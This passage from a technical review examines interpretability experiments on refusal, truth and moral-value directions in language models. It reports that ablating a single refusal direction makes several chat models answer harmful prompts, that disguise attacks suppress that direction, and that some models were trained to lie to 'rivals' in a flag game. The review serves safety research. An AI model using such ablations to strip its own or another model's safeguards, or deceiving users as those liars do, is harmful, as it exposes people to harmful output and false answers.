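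The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Representational independence concerns how strongly the activations express two directions, while separate mechanisms would also require later layers to use them separately. In the example above, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are close to representationally independent if the rest of the state is large and later layers write nothing new along them. Ablating both still does more than ablating either alone, because together they contain all of $r$. The researchers also trained every direction on the same target responses, which they acknowledge may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

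Even if the mechanisms are separate, they aren't redundant, because ablating one of these directions stopped some refusals. In a redundant pair, as in the $\min(1, a+b)$ example, ablating one direction would have had no effect.

### From recognizing harm to refusing

A model may have to represent a request as harmful before it refuses. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, at different token positions. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) cites this among the results that complicate the single-direction account.

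A model can encode harmfulness and refusal separately even if one leads to the other. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing without Acting* that the two directions become nearly unrelated in the deep layers of three chat models. But when steering towards harmfulness made the models read ambiguous prompts as harmful, two of the three refused over 90 percent of those prompts. We would expect this if recognizing harm normally leads to refusal, in which case losing either direction can stop refusal. The third model, Llama-3.1-8B, usually answered with a warning instead, so the connection is not equally strong in every model.

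### Refusal by category

Models also refuse harmless requests, such as those that are incomplete or ask for something the model can't do. Joad and colleagues found a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. These directions were distinct but related, and their pairwise cosine similarities typically ranged from 0.4 to 0.6. Steering Gemma-2-9B along any of them made it refuse at least 92 percent of the prompts it should refuse, but also at least 93 percent of benign ones. The choice of direction mostly affected the wording of the refusals. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests produced replies like "I'm not sure what you mean", while the safety directions produced warnings about harm.

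Ablation gave a less uniform result. Joad and colleagues pooled prompts from all the categories and measured how many refusals stopped when they removed one category's direction, or a single direction built from a mixture of all 11:

| Model | One category's direction | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0–14% | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14–39% | 70% |
| Qwen-7B | 1–74% | 87% |

A simple model shows how one mixed direction could do so much more. Let each category direction be $d_i = c + u_i$, where $c$ is common to all categories and $u_i$ belongs to one. Take all these parts to be perpendicular, with $|c|^2 = |u_i|^2 = \tfrac12$. Any two category directions then have a cosine of 0.5, in the middle of the observed range. If a prompt from category $j$ produces the state $d_j$, ablating another category's direction leaves

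$$d_j - \tfrac12 d_i = \tfrac12 c + u_j - \tfrac12 u_i,$$

so half of the common part survives. Ablating the average of all 11 directions leaves $u_j - \bar u$, where $\bar u$ is the average of the category-specific parts, and removes $c$ completely. If later layers rely mainly on $c$ to refuse, a single ablation is enough, even though every category has its own direction.

Joad and colleagues also found a shared core when they split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. Some refusal features were common to all 11 categories, and a longer list was tied to particular subjects or styles.

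The single-category figures should be read with caution, however. Joad and colleagues write that removing the general safety direction makes safety-related refusals collapse, but removing it stopped only 2 to 14 percent of refusals on the pooled prompts, about two thirds of which concern safety or content policy. Coalson and Hong tested similar directions on two of the same models and found much larger effects.

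Khindkar and Povarova give a clearer example of separation between kinds of refusal. They compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?", in Gemma-2-9B. Before ablation, the model refused 100 percent of both. Ablating 250 sparse-autoencoder features associated with harmful requests reduced refusal of those requests to 55 percent and did not change refusal of the questions. Ablating 250 features associated with the questions reduced refusal of the questions to 35 percent and refusal of harmful requests to 95 percent.

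Each category had only 10 to 20 prompts, and the second effect is weaker than it looks. Based on a language model's grading of the answers, the ablation mostly turned outright refusals into evasions, so the ablated model disclosed little more than before.

Khindkar and Povarova consider whether harmful requests and questions about the model have separate refusal circuits, or separate detectors that feed a shared refusal circuit. They favor separate circuits because the effects of ablation vary across layers differently for the two categories. But two detectors at different depths could also produce that pattern. Ablating the harmful-request features at a late layer also weakened refusal of questions about the model, which would be expected if both kinds of refusal shared a final stage.

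Redundancy requires a second route to refusal for the same prompt. A model that still declines to reveal its system prompt after losing the harmful-request features has kept a different refusal, so it does not show redundancy. The best hint of a second route comes from Prakash, Yeo and colleagues. According to Joad and colleagues, they found refusal features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B that stay dormant unless an intervention suppresses earlier features.

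### Losing one direction in an ordinary model

If ordinary models have backup routes for refusal, the routes are usually too weak to sustain it. Coalson and Hong gave four chat models 200 harmful prompts and had an automated judge count the harmful answers. They ablated either a difference of averages or a direction trained for its effect, then repeated the test on versions of the models that had undergone a new kind of safety training. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers:

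| Model | No ablation | Ordinary model, difference of averages removed | Ordinary model, trained direction removed | After safety training, difference of averages removed | After safety training, trained direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 1.0 | 66.5 | 63.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.5 | 92.0 | 93.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 |
| Gemma2-2B | 2.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemma2-9B | 1.5 | 60.0 | 44.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

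In the ordinary Llama3-8B and Gemma2-2B, removing one direction nearly eliminated refusal. With one direction removed, Gemma2-9B still avoided a harmful answer on 40 to 56 percent of prompts, so one direction supports much of that model's refusal but not all of it.

The results are compatible with all the other studies' findings, since a model can have many refusal directions and still depend on one. Coalson and Hong call such models *fail-open*, an engineering term for a safeguard that stops protecting when one part breaks. A *fail-closed* model would keep refusing even if one direction were disabled.

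Coalson and Hong also have evidence that doesn't depend on removing anything from the model. A version of Gemma2-9B with extra refusal training gave harmful answers to 82 percent of prompts when an attack disguised the requests. The disguise alone reduced activation along the model's refusal direction by 96 percent. When they restored that activation during the reply, the model refused again and harmful answers fell to zero, while a random vector of the same size left them at 80 percent. This is strong evidence that the direction is a cause of refusal in that model.

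### Training a model to refuse without it

Coalson and Hong's training method makes a model rebuild refusal while its existing refusal directions are missing. Each round has three steps:

1. Search the current model for a direction with a strong effect on refusal, and add it to a list.
2. Project every direction on the list out of the activations, at all layers and tokens, whenever the model processes a harmful prompt.
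3. Train the model to refuse under those conditions. On harmless prompts, leave the directions in place and train the model to answer as it did originally.

If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the listed directions, the projection in step 2 is

$$h \to h - QQ^\top h.$$

When the list contains only one direction, this is ordinary ablation. The researchers ran ten rounds, using 5,000 harmful and 4,700 harmless prompts. The original model wrote most of the training answers, including the refusals, so that training would change how the model arrives at a refusal more than how it words one.

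Across five models and six kinds of prompt-based attack, the average rate of harmful answers fell by 90 to 97 percent. The trained models still complied with 88.5 percent of harmless requests on average, more than models with the other robust defenses in the comparison.

The most informative experiment compares the full method with a variant that removes only the newest direction in each round, so the model can still rely on earlier ones. Both versions of Llama3-8B acquired five directions that, when added, made the model refuse more than a fifth of harmless requests. But when Coalson and Hong removed the ten directions cumulatively, harmful answers rose from 0 to 97 percent in the variant and from 0 to 1 percent in the model trained with the full method. The number of directions that can induce refusal therefore barely predicts whether the model will still refuse after they are removed.

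The fully trained model's last round of training required it to refuse with all ten directions removed, as in this test. The 1 percent figure shows that this training carried over to new prompts, but leaves open how well the model would refuse if something that was always present during training were removed.

### What still produces the refusals

With all ten directions removed from every layer and token, something else must be causing the model to refuse. It could be an eleventh direction, a signal spread thinly over many directions, or a nonlinear code that no single direction captures. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds push models towards nonlinear mechanisms, but they haven't identified one.

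The final column of the table shows the result of searching the trained Llama3-8B for a new direction. Removing that direction produced harmful answers to 17 percent of prompts, far more than removing all ten old ones did. Part of the remaining mechanism therefore probably runs along a direction that the list missed. Another possibility is that the new direction overlaps with the old ones, and that the model refuses less reliably when part of their subspace is removed than when all of it is, as it was during training.

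The same trained Llama3-8B showed a larger weakness when tested outside its training conditions. It gave harmful answers to 84 to 88 percent of prompts when an attack interfered with the reply instead of the prompt, so whatever routes to refusal it has can fail at the same time.

Of the ten directions, directions 1 to 5 had average cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.08 with the activations on harmful prompts, close to the 0.10 of the original model's refusal direction. Directions 6 to 10 had similarities near zero on every kind of prompt tested. Removing all ten is therefore barely a stronger test than removing the first five.

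One likely reason is that the method searches for a single direction with a strong effect on refusal, so it may find little once refusal no longer depends on any one direction. Robustness also improved only slightly after six or seven rounds.

Directions 6 to 10 would be dormant rather than redundant if adding them induces refusal even though they barely vary. Coalson and Hong counted how many of the ten directions in Llama3-8B met each condition. Five made the model refuse harmless requests when added, and eight were significantly more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. At least three of the eight must be among directions 6 to 10, so at least three of these directions vary with harmfulness, if only slightly. Only two of the ten lack a significant difference, so at least three of the five that induce refusal are also significantly more active on harmful prompts.

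These counts don't show whether any of directions 6 to 10 are among the five that induce refusal. Any that are would be strong candidates for dormant directions, since their normal variation is probably too small to matter. However, the activations are averaged over all layers, so a direction could still be active in one or two of them.

The first five directions are more likely to drive refusal, because they respond to harmful prompts about as strongly as the original refusal direction does. Two kinds of attack weakened directions 1 and 2 by 53 to 58 percent but directions 3 to 5 by only 25 to 36 percent. Redundant safeguards would ideally weaken unevenly like this.

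But the ablations don't show that any of the five can sustain refusal on its own. Refusal continued with all ten removed, so the unidentified mechanism could have been enough to sustain it in every ablation. To show that direction 3, for example, is a redundant driver, an experimenter would first have to disable every other route, including the unidentified mechanism.

### Reading a single ablation before and after training

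If ablating a single direction stops an ordinary model from refusing, the routes left intact were not enough to produce refusal on those prompts, so the model had no effective redundancy there. Refusal could still depend on several directions, because a chain of directions, an overlapping pair or a shared core with many variations would give the same result.

After fail-closed training, the same ablation usually changes nothing, and that null result is much harder to interpret because the direction could be a redundant driver, a dormant direction or a correlate. An auditor who took the null result as proof that a direction is irrelevant would discard directions 1 to 5 along with directions that really do nothing.

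A null result does support the narrower conclusion that this model can refuse these prompts without this direction. Concluding that no single direction can disable refusal requires a new search of the trained model. Neither newly fitted direction produced any harmful answers to the 200 prompts in Gemma2-9B, but one produced 34 in Llama3-8B.

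## What tests on truth, honesty and moral-value directions establish

Researchers have tested directions for truth, honesty and moral values less thoroughly than refusal directions. Some of these tests changed the model's output and others did not, and both results have more than one possible explanation.

Suppose a model answers truthfully whenever an internal score is above zero. An experimenter steers along a truth direction, or ablates it, and the answers stay the same. At least four explanations fit:

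| Explanation | What happened inside the model | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Correlate | The score doesn't depend on the direction | The null should survive all the checks below |
| Compensated driver | The direction affected the score, but later components moved it back | Hold the later components at their ordinary values |
| Redundant driver | Another direction was enough to keep the score above zero | Remove both directions together |
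| Wrong dose | The score rose from −3 to −2, which is still below zero | Try larger doses, and measure the score as well as the answers |

If steering changes a model's answers, the model may use the direction in ordinary runs, or the intervention may have switched on a dormant pathway. Steering can also change answers for reasons unrelated to truth, for example by making the model favor one of the options.

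### Truth directions in a lying game

*The Truth Was Never Gone* tested truth directions in a game. The system prompt gives the value of a flag, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial so that neither letter always means "1".

The study trained two probes to read the flag's value from the activations, one on conversations with allies only and the other on conversations with both allies and rivals. With allies, the true value and the value the model should report are always the same, so the training labels can't show which of these values the first probe reads.

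In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through reinforcement learning to lie to every rival, the ally-only probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked them in almost exactly the wrong order. It behaved like a readout of the answer the model was supposed to give. The mixed probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same conversations.

The next experiment steered the models along each probe's direction at layer 32 of 42, just before the answer. The first steering vectors were at most 8.6 percent of the activation's typical length. Steering the trained liar along the mixed direction never produced a truthful answer to a rival. With steering, a version of Gemma that was instructed but not trained to lie told rivals the truth 21 to 23 percent of the time, about as often as without it.

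The trained liar's result is weak evidence because its truth rate started at zero (a *floor effect*). The rate could not fall, and it could rise only if steering reversed the model's preference between the two letters.

The instructed model had a less obvious floor. Its truth rate averaged about 21 percent, but was 42 percent when the flag was 1 and zero when the flag was 0. A decrease could therefore appear only in the trials where the flag was 1, which were about half of the total.

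Larger doses, up to 1.37 times the activation's typical length, showed that the two directions differed in their effect. The instructed model's truth rate on flag-1 trials ranged between 37 and 52 percent with the mixed direction, and between 16 and 93 percent with the ally-only direction. The mixed direction therefore influenced the answer much less, even though it read the truth perfectly and the ally-only direction read it backwards.

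The mixed direction still can't be dismissed as a correlate, because its effect depended heavily on the dose and the layer. In a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained to lie, a dose of 1.09 along the ally-only direction made every flag-1 answer truthful, while the same dose along the mixed direction had no effect. Doubling the mixed-direction dose to 2.18 made 57 percent of those answers truthful. In the instructed Gemma, both directions controlled the answer completely at layer 24 with doses of 0.92 or more, but had little effect at layer 40.

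The successes are ambiguous too. At layer 24, a large positive dose made the model report "1" whatever the flag's value, so its reports to rivals were true on every flag-1 trial and false on every flag-0 trial. The direction might represent "the flag is 1", or it might make the model report "1" without representing the flag. The steering results in *BACH-V* are similarly ambiguous because the option that expressed the value was usually option A.

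### A falsehood the model accepts

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied how Minerva-7B, a chat model trained mainly on Italian and English, responds to falsehoods in prompts. They took 25 facts and presented a false version of each in five ways. When a prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model made one to four errors, depending on the wording. When the question assumed the falsehood, for example by asking how many people live in "London, capital of France", the model accepted it 18 times.

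The model made 29 errors in total. In 25 of them, the correct name was still among the ten words most strongly represented in the later layers, according to a *Jacobian lens*, a method that translates activations into words the model could say. Davide and Collovà then removed a direction from every token at layers 19 to 29 and had the model answer again:

| Direction removed | Correct answers restored | Answers changed in any way |
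|---|---|---|
| False name | 11 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Correct name | 0 | 12 |
| Unrelated word | 0 | 3 |
| Random direction | 0 | 7 |
| Truth probe | 0 | 3 |

The controls make the first result convincing. A random direction is a weak control in an ablation test because, in a space with 4,096 dimensions, it holds on average only 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it barely changes the activation. The direction for the correct name is a better control, since removing it changed 12 answers and corrected none. Two people graded the answers from the false-name and random-direction tests without knowing which direction had been removed.

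The false name's direction therefore helped sustain the false answers, but it represents a particular word, not truth in general. When Davide and Collovà removed the correct name's direction on prompts the model had answered correctly, the name disappeared from 99 of 116 answers. One answer said the *Mona Lisa* was the work of an artist "named Italian painter". Ablating these directions controls which name the model can say, so the experiment doesn't identify a direction for honesty.

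Davide and Collovà conclude from the probe's result that being able to decode a concept doesn't imply control over what the model says. This is true in general, but the result doesn't show that the probe's direction is only a correlate. The probe was most accurate at layer 10, where it distinguished true from false premises 77 percent of the time, and was only about 61 percent accurate in the layers where they removed its direction. If the model uses the signal at layer 10, removing it from layer 19 onwards may be too late.

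The outcome they measured also doesn't match what the probe detects, which is that a premise is false. That signal doesn't include the correct answer. If the model uses the signal, it probably does so to reject falsehoods, so removing it should make the model accept more of them. Any effect should therefore appear in the 96 prompts with false premises that the model answered correctly. An experimenter could remove the probe's direction from layer 10 onwards on those prompts and count the new errors. Training a second probe after the ablation would show whether the signal was still readable along other directions.

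### General and domain-specific truth

A truth direction can work for many kinds of statement or only one. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, looked for both kinds of direction using statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They also included cases where a model changed its answer to agree with the user, which they call sycophantic lying.

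General directions were found by training a probe on all the domains, projecting its direction out of the activations, training another probe on what remained, and repeating. The general directions were then removed, and each domain was searched separately for directions specific to it. In Llama-3.3-70B, the first five general directions were at right angles to one another, and each distinguished truth from falsehood well in every domain. The domain-specific directions were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in others.

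They tested whether such directions affect answers in Llama-8B, using 1,024 factual questions. Each question had a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They added −2 times a direction at layer 15 and measured

$$\Delta = \big[\log P(\text{right}) - \log P(\text{wrong})\big]_{\text{steered}} - \big[\log P(\text{right}) - \log P(\text{wrong})\big]_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

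The average effect was +0.05 for the domain-specific directions and −0.07 for the general direction. Assuming natural logarithms, if the right answer was ten times as probable as the wrong one before steering, it would become 10.5 times as probable with the domain-specific directions and 9.3 times as probable with the general direction.

Ying and colleagues interpret this as evidence that domain-specific directions influence the model's answers, while general directions may be useful only for monitoring. But a single dose with one sign can't show that a direction fails to steer. The general direction had the larger effect, although it moved the answers the wrong way at a dose of −2. If the response is roughly linear, a dose of +2 would move them the right way by about 0.07.

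They suggest that the general direction lowered the score because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, while the questions tested only facts. The direction specific to sycophantic lying lowered the score even more, which is consistent with this explanation. It would explain why the score fell instead of rising, but it would also mean that the model responds to the general direction.

Part of the effect may be unrelated to truth. It was smallest when the model favored the wrong answer and largest when the model was already confident in the right one, where it averaged about +0.10 for domain-specific directions and −0.11 for the general direction. Sharpening all of the model's preferences by a few percent would produce much the same pattern as the domain-specific directions, and flattening them would produce a pattern like the general direction's. The steering design doesn't include random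 directions of the same length, so it can't show how much of the effect any disturbance would produce.

### Moral foundations

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* reports both ablation and steering for the six moral foundations in OLMo-2 7B. Each foundation's direction comes from sentences about that foundation and matching neutral sentences. The measure, called specificity, is the effect on text about the target foundation minus the effect on text about the others. For ablation, specificity was −0.12 at layer 4 and −0.32 at layer 14, so the selective damage grew with depth. Steering gave these results:

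| Dose | Specificity | Specificity per unit of dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | +0.16 | 0.08 |
| 5 | +0.61 | 0.12 |
| 10 | +1.85 | 0.19 |
| 20 | +3.59 | 0.18 |

The effect always increased with the dose, as we would expect from a driver. But the effect per unit of dose more than doubled between doses of 2 and 10. Large doses may have activated a dormant pathway that added to the effect of the normal one, though ordinary nonlinearity could also produce this pattern. According to the study, its largest effects came from activations outside the model's usual range, so the results at doses of 1 and 2 are more informative about normal runs than the much larger result at 20.

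These checks lack both random directions as controls and a control matched to the direction's role in the network. For the ablations, the missing matched control matters more. Text about care has a large projection on the care direction by construction, so removing that direction changes the activations for this text more than removing a random direction would. The same would be true of a direction that represented hospitals, if the sentences about care often mentioned them.

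It would be fairer to ablate a non-moral direction that varies as much as the moral ones on the same text. The study had already built directions for sentiment, tense and four other non-moral concepts in the smaller OLMo-2 1B, but only to compare their geometry. The moral directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26 with one another, compared with 0.013 for the non-moral ones, so they share something that the others do not. This could be emotional intensity, since moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged. Ablating a direction for emotional intensity would show how much of the damage depends on moral content.

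### One value, two directions

A model can express a value because of its training or because it is prompted to. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using Schwartz's ten values and 26,334 user messages from real conversations. A chat model answered each message once with an empty system prompt and once when prompted to prioritize a value. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each response expressed the value.

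For every value, Han and colleagues computed an *intrinsic* direction and a *prompted* direction, each from the difference in averages between responses that did and didn't express the value. The two directions partly overlapped, and the paper reports that both have a strong causal effect on value expression. The part unique to the intrinsic direction made responses more varied, while the part unique to the prompted direction made models follow instructions more closely, even in attempts to bypass their safety training.

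The prompted direction has the same problem as the ally-only truth probe. Every system prompt in that condition tells the model to prioritize the value, so a response that expresses the value also follows the instruction, and the labels can't separate the two. The effect on instruction-following is therefore unsurprising, and the part unique to the prompted direction may have little to do with the value itself.

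To isolate what is unique to the intrinsic direction, one of the study's methods subtracts its projection onto the prompted direction:

$$v_{\text{int}} - \frac{v_{\text{int}}\cdot v_{\text{prompt}}}{v_{\text{prompt}}\cdot v_{\text{prompt}}}\,v_{\text{prompt}}.$$

The remainder is at right angles to the prompted direction, but it can still act through a driver that both directions share. Let $r$ be the only driver of the value, and let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be directions with no effect, all three of length one and at right angles to one another. Suppose

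$$v_{\text{int}} = \frac{r+e_1}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{r+e_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The formula then gives $(\tfrac12 r + e_1 - \tfrac12 e_2)/\sqrt2$, which still contains the shared driver $r$. Rescaled to length one, this direction has a projection of 0.41 on $r$, compared with 0.71 for the original direction. Steering along it therefore pushes $r$ more than half as hard as before, and an experimenter could mistake the effect for a second mechanism.

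The study's other decomposition avoids the problem in this example. It finds one axis that the two directions share and another along which they differ. When the directions have equal length, the second axis is parallel to $v_{\text{int}} - v_{\text{prompt}}$, or $(e_1 - e_2)/\sqrt2$ here, which contains no $r$. If steering along that axis still changed how strongly a model expressed the value, that would be better evidence that the two directions work differently.

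Two separate mechanisms may still not be redundant. One might operate only when a prompt mentions the value and the other only when it doesn't, much as different categories of request can have different refusal directions. They would be redundant if a prompted model kept expressing the value when either direction was removed but stopped when both were.

### Joint ablation, whole-state patching and freezing

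*The Truth Was Never Gone* also tried removing several directions together from the trained liar. It trained a probe for the flag, removed the probe's direction, and repeated the process up to eight times. It then trained a new probe to check whether the flag was still readable:

| Directions removed | Readability at layer 24 | Readability at layer 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.939 | 0.600 |
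| 4 | 0.913 | 0.591 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.608 |

Probes trained on shuffled labels at layer 32 reached about 0.58, so none of the ablations there quite removed the flag. The model still told allies the truth at least 99.8 percent of the time. The study rightly treats this result as uninformative about whether the model needs the removed directions, because other directions still carried the flag's value. The model may rely on one of those directions, or it may have had a redundant copy all along. The measure also started at its ceiling of 100 percent, so it could have missed a large drop in the model's confidence.

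The same study patched the whole state from a conversation with an ally into one with a rival. This flipped 95.5 to 100 percent of answers in versions of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B that reliably lied to rivals, so the state at that place influences the answer. But the patch replaces all the information in the state, including whether the user is an ally or a rival. In the game's matched prompts, the flag has the same value in both conversations, so the patch would change the user's role without changing the truth.

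Applying Tanyel and Ayvaz's whole-state comparison to the truth direction would require two conversations with rivals that differ only in the flag's value.

The other tests of truth and moral foundations lack these comparisons. Davide and Collovà removed one direction at a time, though across several layers, and did not patch whole states. Ying and colleagues removed several truth directions together, then trained new probes on the remaining activations. Their causal test steered the model but did not run it with those directions removed. The moral-foundation study removed one foundation's direction at a time and did not patch whole states.

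None of these four designs holds later components at their ordinary values during an intervention, so self-repair could explain any case where removing a truth direction had little effect. This is a realistic concern for truth in particular, because *Every Ablation Is a Dose* found later units that partly offset changes to the signal behind True/False verdicts. Removing Minerva's probe direction left 22 of 25 answers unchanged, and freezing the later components would show whether they compensated in a similar way.
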